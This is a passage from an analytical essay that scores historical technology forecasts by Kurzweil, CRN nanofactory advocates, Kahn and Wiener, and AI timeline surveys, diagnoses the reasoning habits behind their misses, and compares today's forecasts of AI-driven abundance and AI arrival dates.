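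The critics deserve credit for this, but being right about one late technology isn't strong evidence of foresight. Most radical technologies don't arrive within twenty years of being proposed, so someone who says "not soon" to everything will usually be right. That person would have been badly wrong about the growth of solar power and AI. To show skill, a critic would have to identify in advance which technologies would be late, and no one has scored a group of critics to see whether they can.

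*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that educated people at any given time greatly underestimate what will become technically possible. Futurists judge this much better, according to the post, but they expect inventions too soon and are poor at guessing which will sell. This fits the dispute over mechanosynthesis quite well, since Drexler was right that it could work and his followers were wrong about when. But the post is based on an impression rather than a scored sample of forecasts.

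### Other long-range forecasters

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, perhaps the most respected work of professional futurism of its time. The book lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) uses a 2002 study by Richard Albright to examine how they turned out.

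Albright asked eight experts to mark each forecast independently on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What?" for a baffling failure. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was "Okay", the second-best grade, or better. About 45 percent passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kurzweil's forecasts also tended to be more accurate on computers and communications than on other subjects.

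Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book makes this unlikely. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the main list more likely than that. If they gave each forecast a 90 percent chance and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was:

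0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Kahn and Wiener's score is far worse than always answering "50 percent" would earn, and about as bad as Kurzweil's 0.42 for his 2009 forecasts. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead instead of ten, but many of their forecasts were also vaguer. Muehlhauser warns that 45 percent is hard to judge, since nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected.

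Luu takes a much harsher view of futurists. To avoid choosing only the failures, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to check. Every one of them had a poor record. Several, including Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, had written mostly in terms too vague to mark. Because he had found nobody good, he then added some forecasters whom he remembered as accurate:

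| Forecaster | How Luu chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia's list | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | Wikipedia's list | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | From memory | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | From memory | 100% |

Luu attributes the difference mainly to knowledge. The poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew superficially, while Yegge had worked at Amazon and Google and knew the technology in depth. Luu admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory may have biased the comparison. Accuracy also means little on its own. Caplan got his perfect score largely by betting against other people's rash predictions, and a forecaster who did only that would never foresee anything new.

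Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, reached a more favorable verdict in a 2022 post called *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned a firm, Arb Research, to collect and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions Arb could settle, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this respectable given how difficult some of the predictions were, and was particularly impressed by Asimov.

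Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they looked at different people and marked them differently. Strictness alone can account for a large gap, as the range of scores for Kurzweil shows. They also had different questions. Karnofsky asked whether long-range forecasting is so hopeless that people should ignore it, and a record of nearly half right is enough to answer no. Luu wanted to know which methods deserve trust, and a forecaster who is wrong more often than right, and never finds out why, is a bad example to follow. Both conclusions can be true. Luu's is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular forecast, although neither he nor Karnofsky had a baseline for comparison.

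### AI came first

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". They were right that progress towards emulation is easier to measure. Researchers can state what fraction of a mouse's brain they have mapped, but they still argue about how to measure general intelligence. Yet AI has advanced much faster than emulation. Yudkowsky's hope that AI would come before nanotechnology seems to be coming true, though not by 2010 or through his plan.

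A clear measure of the remaining work doesn't speed it up. It probably mattered more that AI was useful long before it was finished. Developers can sell a program that translates badly and use the money to improve it, but half of a mouse's connectome doesn't reproduce half of its behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom never forecast that emulation would arrive before AI, so this wasn't a failed forecast, but readers who assumed that emulation was closer because its progress was easier to measure would have picked the wrong technology.

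Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has kept to that date ever since. Most experts thought this much too early. At a conference in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 percent of those polled said that computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said they never would. Later surveys asked for probabilities:

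| Survey | Respondents | Median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at an Oxford conference | 2050 |
| Vincent Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, including leading AI researchers | 2040 |
| Katja Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 |

The surveys used different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard, asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Kurzweil's Turing test is probably easier to meet than either standard, so his forecast is closer to the experts' forecasts than the dates suggest.

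Hanson was even more pessimistic. Around 2012 he asked AI researchers he knew how far their specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, from which he calculated that reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total.

His estimate now looks badly wrong, and some of the surveys' shorter-range forecasts have already failed. Grace and colleagues asked a few dozen respondents when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The median answer was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The milestone came nine years after the survey instead of 34, a delay ratio of about 0.3.

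As of December 2026, Kurzweil's forecast has three years left to run. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires a harder test, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours. AI models can now write complex software and prove difficult theorems, but they still fall short of skilled people in some long, open-ended work, and forecasts published in 2026 still disagree by decades about when that will change. Kurzweil's date is no longer far-fetched, and it already looks more plausible than most of the experts' median dates did when they were given.

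If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right for only some of his reasons. As with solar power, he may have predicted the result but not the technology that produced it. He expected cheaper computing to make human-level AI possible, and the enormous growth in computing has been essential to modern systems. But he also expected engineers to develop the software by learning how the brain works. Developers instead used huge amounts of text and other data to train networks only loosely inspired by the brain.

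### Worse, or wrong in a different way?

CRN did worse than its critics, and it was as overconfident in saying "almost certainly" as Kahn and Wiener were in saying "very likely". Kurzweil did about as well as other well-known futurists. The evidence doesn't show that transhumanists as a group forecast worse than their contemporaries, although nobody has scored both groups' forecasts by the same rules.

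The transhumanists were wrong in a different way from the officials and the AI experts. CRN and Kurzweil predicted particular machines, and it is easy to check that no nanofactory exists. Roco predicted a total, which a broad enough definition could make true. The transhumanists' failures are therefore more conspicuous, but their forecasts are also more informative, because whether they came true depended less on who judged them.

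The AI experts made the opposite mistake from CRN. People who trusted CRN in 2003 would have prepared for a machine that was never built, while people who trusted the 2016 survey would have been unprepared for systems that arrived decades earlier than it predicted.

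## Which habits of reasoning produced the misses?

The best-supported explanation for the missed forecasts is that Kurzweil and others extrapolated the growth of computing power to problems that computers alone couldn't solve. CRN instead argued that physics allowed a nanofactory, then gave dates that didn't follow from that argument. Five other habits may have contributed, but the evidence that they did is weaker, partly because nanotechnology stalled so early that some later mistakes couldn't have affected the outcome.

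All seven habits also appear in forecasts that turned out well. A habit that is equally common in successful and failed forecasts can't explain the failures.

### From physics to a date

Showing that physics permits a machine removes one reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show how many problems engineers will have to solve or how long each will take. CRN nonetheless concluded, because nobody had found a mistake in the theory, that the machine would "almost certainly" exist by 2020. This error was avoidable, since Drexler and his co-authors also relied on physics in 1991 but declined to give a date.

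Physical law is a better guide to whether a machine will work for some machines than for others. In *Falsifiable design* (2007), a post on his blog Unenumerated, the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote that he thought consistency with physical law was enough mainly in computer science and the simplest parts of physics. His example of a safe case was the Apollo programme, whose engineers could calculate the route to the Moon from well-tested laws and build the rocket largely by scaling up earlier ones. NASA met President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the 1960s. Szabo warned that new materials and new chemical reactions are much harder to predict, and a nanofactory needs both.

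The obvious gap in CRN's reasoning is fairly strong evidence against this habit. It is less clear how much the physics influenced CRN's dates, since CRN also pointed to progress in related technologies.

### Measuring one thing and forecasting another

Forecasters tend to extrapolate computing power because it has a long and precise record, even when progress depends on a slower step with no such record, such as learning how neurons respond to signals. Kurzweil did this when he forecast brain models by the mid-2020s.

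*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes a type of argument, common in forecasts of AI, that it calls "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, works out when a computer will match it, and gives that year as the date for AI.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", work that needs only effort and money, from "insight". People predict grind fairly well. Even video game release dates, though often too optimistic, are seldom absurd. The timing of insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala asked, for example, how anyone could estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture. An argument from computing power assumes that only grind remains, and they found that forecasters often did not defend that assumption.

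Brain emulation comes close to a direct test of whether computing was the bottleneck. If it had been, emulations should have appeared soon after the hardware. The Frontier supercomputer has had roughly enough speed and memory for a simple model of the human brain since 2022, yet nobody can emulate a worm. This is the strongest evidence against any of the seven habits.

Kurzweil reasoned in much the same way about AI, but it did little harm there. The method works if the inputs the forecaster hasn't measured turn out to be plentiful. In AI, computing power was one of the main bottlenecks, and the internet already held much of the data that developers needed.

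### Lost conditions and long chains

A conditional forecast becomes misleading when people repeat the date without the condition. Freitas said in 2007 that a nanofactory would take 16 years if someone spent about $900 million on it. If his forecast were shortened to "a nanofactory by 2023", it would be a miss.

But Freitas and Hanson both kept their conditions. Phoenix came closer to the mistake when he wrote that molecular nanotechnology would "surely" become a priority, which turned the need for funding into a second forecast that also failed. With so few clear examples, the evidence that losing conditions caused the misses is weak, and it is more likely that losing them misled readers.

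Dropping a condition from a forecast does no harm if the condition is almost certain to hold. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The generalised version of Moore's law drops the condition about production, so cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on data for 51 products and technologies and found that they usually forecast about equally well.

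Forecasters can use the calendar instead of counting units because cumulative production tends to grow at a steady rate. If a product becomes 20 percent cheaper each time cumulative production doubles, and that takes two years, its cost falls by about 11 percent a year. If production stopped, forecasts based on time would be very different from those based on cumulative production.

Forecasters can also become overconfident by treating a chain of steps as one step. Kurzweil's medical nanobots need the four capabilities on Freitas and Merkle's list, a robot design that works in blood, a way to control billions of robots at once, and successful clinical trials. Suppose each of these seven steps has an 80 percent chance of success by 2029, given that the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all seven succeed is:

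0.8^7 = 0.21

Each step toward the nanobots looks likely to succeed, but the chance that all of them do is only about one in five. For a 50 percent chance overall, each step would need about a 91 percent chance of success.

This calculation is easy to abuse. A sceptic could split each of the seven steps in two, give every half an 80 percent chance, and reduce the overall probability to 4 percent without learning anything. Multiplying seven separate guesses will also usually give too low a figure unless the percentages allow for alternative routes and for the fact that success at one step often makes the next more likely.

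Forecasters can safely treat a long series of steps as one step when every step already works. Making a computer chip takes hundreds of steps, but engineers were improving a process that already ran from beginning to end. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, find that the cost of a transistor fell by an average of about 40 percent a year over nearly four decades.

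No transhumanist in the record gave probabilities for the separate steps, so the idea that this mistake made them overconfident is only a guess. It also can't fully explain CRN's misses. Researchers have only begun to master the first of Freitas and Merkle's four capabilities, so the forecasts would have failed even if the other three had been easy.

### Fixed routes and self-copying machines

Kurzweil often forecast both a result and the technology that would produce it. He expected nanotechnology to make solar panels cheap, brain research to produce AI, and nanobots to scan the brain. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI unless somebody hurried the development of AI. Such details can make a forecast more convincing, but they also make it less likely to come true, because the details have to be right as well as the result.

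The transhumanists clearly had this habit, but it explains few of their missed dates. Solar panels became cheap through silicon, and AI advanced without a full understanding of the brain. In both cases, an unexpected route kept the forecast from failing.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest a test of whether a forecast depends too much on one course of events. The forecaster imagines that history had gone a little differently, in ways the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still hold. Hanson's growth forecast does badly on this test. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the Industrial Revolution could plausibly have started in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had had little coal. Hanson's method would then have given a different date for the next jump. Moore's law does better, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The test is informal,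 and a historian who thinks the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen when it did would rate Hanson's model higher.

Self-copying machines appeal to forecasters because they seem to remove the slow work of building factories. But most of the difficulty is then in making the first machine, which has to produce all its own parts accurately enough for the copies to work too. That machine may well take longer to develop than an ordinary one that makes only one product.

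Biotechnology companies already avoid much of this work. They put the gene for a useful protein into bacteria or yeast, and the cells multiply and make it. This works because evolution had already produced cells that copy themselves. Software is also cheap to copy, so Hanson had good reason to expect the millionth emulated worker to cost far less than the first.

The nanotechnologists had no such machine to begin with. Their reliance on self-copying explains why they expected a sudden change, but not why CRN thought it would probably come by 2015, so the evidence that this reliance caused the misses is weak. Ordinary manufacturing can also cut costs enormously, though slowly. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of solar capacity fell from $256 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, or about 2,330-fold after adjusting for inflation.

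### Forecasting one's own cause

People who devote their careers to a technology may expect it soon because they want it badly, because they need to persuade funders, or because they were already optimistic when they entered the field. CRN had all of these reasons, as did many people outside transhumanism. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, and they list vested interest among the possible causes of bias in expert opinion.

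Some critics suspected that forecasters were swayed by the hope of living to see their predictions come true. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab compared the dates that people had publicly predicted for mind uploading with the years in which those people would turn 70. The years matched, but she didn't keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that people tend to place the technologies they hope for just within their own lifetimes. Kelly's own collection of Singularity forecasts gave the law only weak support, because just half of the dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming that everyone lived to 100.

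Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on forecasts of AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's year of death for 55 of them, and they calculated the gap between that year and the predicted arrival of AI.

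If the law held, most of the gaps would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each forecaster's expected death, about 18 percent would have fallen in that window by chance.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test, based on age. If the law held, older forecasters would expect AI sooner, because they have less time left to live. But the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017, which is practically zero.

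Fear of death therefore doesn't seem to explain the dates for AI. AI Impacts points out that it might still affect forecasts of uploading, which could save the forecaster's life more directly. The same could be true of medical nanobots. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 at the end of 2029, the latest date he originally gave for them. That fits the law, but one case is very weak evidence.

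Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to attract interest but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong quickly. They also wrongly concluded that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil was in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and credited it to their decision to publish the data. The mistake doesn't affect the lifetime test, which didn't compare experts with non-experts.

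Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's profession. The table combines his results with the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
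| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People did expect AI sooner if it was their own cause. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers three explanations: the researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take, optimists are more likely to enter the field, or the researchers know something that others don't. All three would produce similar graphs, so the data can't show which is right. After the progress of the past few years, 2033 looks much more plausible than 2101. There is good evidence that people committed to a cause predict earlier dates, but much less that commitment makes their forecasts worse.

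### When a cost curve can be trusted

Extrapolation worked well for goods that factories were already making in large numbers. To measure how well, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a clear downward trend. From each point in the past, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous six years of data, which give five yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts this way and compared them with actual costs.

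Their model assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. The average squared error should then grow in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term reflects random shocks, which accumulate, and the second reflects errors in the estimated trend, which compound with every further year. If m is 5, the formula gives 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these figures, so it is about three times as large at 20 years as at five. A longer record helps a great deal, since using 33 past changes instead of five cuts the 20-year figure from 100 to 32.

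The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the model matched the errors well. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although they had less data for these.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide a range can be when it reflects the real uncertainty. Their formula gave a central estimate for 2025 of about 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about 5 cents to $1.30. The actual price was about 7 cents.

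This success was limited to technologies that were already getting cheaper. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond left out include nuclear power, crude oil, maize and sugar. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago. A forecaster who assumes that any given new invention will get cheaper as microchips did will therefore usually be wrong.

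Design explains some of the difference. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt compared 12 low-carbon technologies and, according to IIT Delhi's summary, concluded that costs fall more slowly for technologies that are complex or need a lot of customisation. Solar panels are simple and nearly identical everywhere, while nuclear power stations are complex and have to suit their sites.

Sievert and colleagues (2024) later turned this into a forecasting method by asking experts to rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation, which they judge more reliably than future costs. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, the resulting cost ranges overlapped by 83 to 100 percent with the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power.

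New technologies are still hard to forecast, even with these methods. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The two main types use different materials and manufacturing methods. If a forecaster puts both on one cost curve, building only the first type appears to make the second cheaper, even if nobody is making it. CRN made a similar mistake when it took progress in other kinds of nanotechnology as a sign that nanofactories were getting closer.

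In 2005 solar panels and computer chips had long price records and growing production. The nanofactory had neither, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. Kurzweil's solar forecasts show that extrapolating from a sound trend still gives wrong results when the starting figure is wrong.

Refusing to extrapolate can mislead forecasters just as badly. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, or about 23 percent over the decade. The actual fall was 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent. Many energy models set a minimum price for solar, and the actual price repeatedly fell below it. The modellers didn't intend these projections as forecasts, but the projections still inform climate policy. A simple forecast from Wright's law, published in 2010, was far more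 accurate.

### Ranges and falsifiable designs

Giving a range is a good habit, but the range has to be wide enough. CRN gave three dates instead of one and was still far too confident. Similarly, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that energy experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than those from models. The models had also predicted 2019 costs better, although every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

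Farmer and Lafond could base the width of their forecast range on thousands of past errors, but someone forecasting the first nanofactory has no such record. Phoenix's outer limit of 30 years was wiser than CRN's 17, but he had no way to calculate a limit.

A forecaster with no past errors to learn from can at least list what would prove the design wrong. In the 2007 Unenumerated post, Szabo calls this "falsifiable design". He started from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it. Nobody could meet that standard for a nanofactory, so he proposed a weaker one, under which the designer should list every untested assumption and describe experiments to test each one. Successful experiments would lead towards a working machine, while failures would show that the design probably couldn't work. He thought proposals without such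 a list should carry no weight in important decisions.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap comes closest to this standard. They named their main uncertainties and proposed a test for one of them. Armstrong and Sotala singled out brain emulation as one of the few routes to AI with testable predictions along the way. Partly because of this, one can still say what the field lacks 18 years after the roadmap.

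Szabo's method doesn't produce dates, and it is only as good as its list of uncertainties. In the comments under his post, he wrote that Drexler's proposal involved mostly "one big chemical uncertainty", mechanosynthesis, surrounded by more predictable mechanical and software engineering. CBN has since reduced the chemical uncertainty, but several of Jones's untested objections are mechanical.

### Is this only hindsight?

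The fairest diagnoses of a failed forecast are those made in advance, because faults are easy to find afterward. Several critics made such diagnoses. Szabo named both Drexler and Kurzweil in his 2007 post, three years before CRN's earliest date. Jones rejected the 15-year timeline in the mid-2000s. Freitas doubted in 2007 that cheap goods would quickly follow the first assembler. By Kurzweil's account, critics in 2005 were already arguing that software would hold AI back even if the hardware arrived.

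Some of the other tools were also available in 2005. Anyone could have multiplied together the chances of seven steps, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown in 1983 that people overestimate the chance of several events all happening. Maes had given her talk in 1993, and Rodney Brooks had since described it in a book. Nuclear power was already an example of a new technology that had become more expensive.

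Other lessons do depend on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges, Armstrong and Sotala's test and the research on complexity all came later. Forecasters in 2005 would also have struggled to predict that silicon would beat newer kinds of solar panel, or that AI could advance so far without a theory of the brain.

Critics' early warnings don't prove that they diagnosed the problem correctly, because some of their warnings also look bad today, such as Smalley's "never". A better test would be to sort a large number of old forecasts by their reasoning, without looking at the results, and then check which kinds failed more often. The database that Armstrong and Sotala used labels how forecasters reached their dates, but only 15 of those dates had passed by 2012, and all 15 forecasts had failed, so the data couldn't separate good methods from bad ones. The case against the seven habits depends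 on a few dozen forecasts, many by the same people, whereas Farmer and Lafond have thousands of results to compare for cost curves.

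## Do today's forecasts of AI-driven abundance reason the same way?

Today's forecasts avoid some of the old mistakes and repeat others. Hardly anyone now infers a date from the laws of physics, as CRN did, and one forecast describes the bottlenecks that could slow progress more carefully than almost any forecast from the 2000s. But several forecasters still use progress in computing or AI to predict when medicine, energy and manufacturing will change. Most of them also assume AI far more capable than today's, and estimates of when such AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years.

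### What the forecasters now promise

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the 5 to 10 years after that, he expects biology to advance as much as it otherwise would in 50 to 100 years. This would eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

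Amodei then lists what could hold such a system back. Cells and animals take time to grow, data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits. Of the earlier forecasters, only Sandberg and Bostrom were as open about what could go wrong. Amodei also thinks that mind uploading probably falls outside his 5-to-10-year forecast, even with powerful AI.

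His later statements are shorter and bolder. On 23 September 2026 he said that curing most diseases within 5 to 10 years sounded hard but could happen if AI were applied at every stage of biomedical research (Sina, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*, 2026). The occasion was the discovery by Claude, Anthropic's AI, of a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026).

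Seven weeks later, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay made the timeline conditional on powerful AI and set different goals for the four diseases. The essay promised only better treatment for heart disease. Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026) reports that in August Amodei had conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered.

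In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely" bring AI systems that could reach novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do real-world tasks. The first forecast has come true. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* how much the second depends on the word "may". By Armstrong's profit test, that forecast is of little use because nobody could plan around it.

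Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks the cost of intelligence will eventually fall to near the cost of electricity, much as the price of aluminium did. His forecast therefore depends on cheap power, and the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* list energy as the "binding constraint" on building chips. He closes by promising intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission used about electricity in 1954, before nuclear power became more expensive.

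Elon Musk expects robots to make work optional and governments to pay everyone a "universal high income". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of "radical abundance" and of ending disease. He has also suggested that AI could cut the time needed to develop a drug from ten years to months or even weeks (Ramesh, 2026). Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps his old dates for human-level AI and the Singularity.

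The forecast closest to those of the 2000s comes from Forethought, a research non-profit. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally nanotechnology produces tiny machines that could copy themselves in days or weeks. They call the last stage very speculative.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Due | Condition |
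|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | 50–100 years of biological progress | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives and "everything goes right" |
| Amodei, in Sina | September 2026 | Most diseases cured | 2031–2036 | AI applied throughout biomedical research |
| Amodei, in TechSpot | November 2026 | Four major diseases "relics of the past" | Before November 2036 | None attached to the date |
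| Altman | June 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | 2030s | Good governance, for wider abundance |
| Musk | November 2025 | Work becomes optional | 2035–2045 | AI and robotics keep improving |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | Disease could end | "Maybe" by about 2035 | None attached to the date |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Human-level AI, then medical nanobots | 2029, then the 2030s or early 2040s | None |
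| Hadshar and Davidson | June 2025 | Robot-run industry doubles about once a year | No calendar date | AI can already do all mental work |

All of these predictions are still open. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) nevertheless scores 18 predictions from Amodei's essay and estimates that the world is 18 percent of the way to fulfilling them. The scores are one site's judgements, and the average gives the end of most cancer the same weight as better government services. The tracker also has no 2024 baseline, so it can't show how much of the 18 percent is progress made since then.

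### When the AI is supposed to arrive

The earliest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

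In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

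| Source | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferred to the best humans | 2027 |
| Amodei, in Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 2027–2029, near-certain by 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
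| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, since replacing researchers at one AI company is a much narrower task than outperforming surgeons, administrators, judges and novelists as well. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is harder than the panel's, and the date is about twenty years earlier, so the two groups do disagree.

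The dates AI researchers predict also depend on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the time needed for deployment. This is probably wrong, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Most of the 69-year gap seems to arise because one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations. Dates that vary this much with the question are weak support for any forecast of abundance.

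The AI Futures Project's dates combine measurements with judgements. Its original model used time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The evaluation group METR tracks these horizons, which have grown quickly. But forecasters still have to judge how long a horizon an AI needs to automate coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because a new AI model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

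In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group said that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and put more weight on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method estimates how quickly uplift minus one is doubling:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, and the gain over their unaided speed doubles every six months. They would be 5 times as fast after three doublings, or 18 months, and 17 times as fast after five, or 30 months. The required speedup is again a judgement, but as long as the trend continues, a mistake about it shifts the forecast by months rather than decades.

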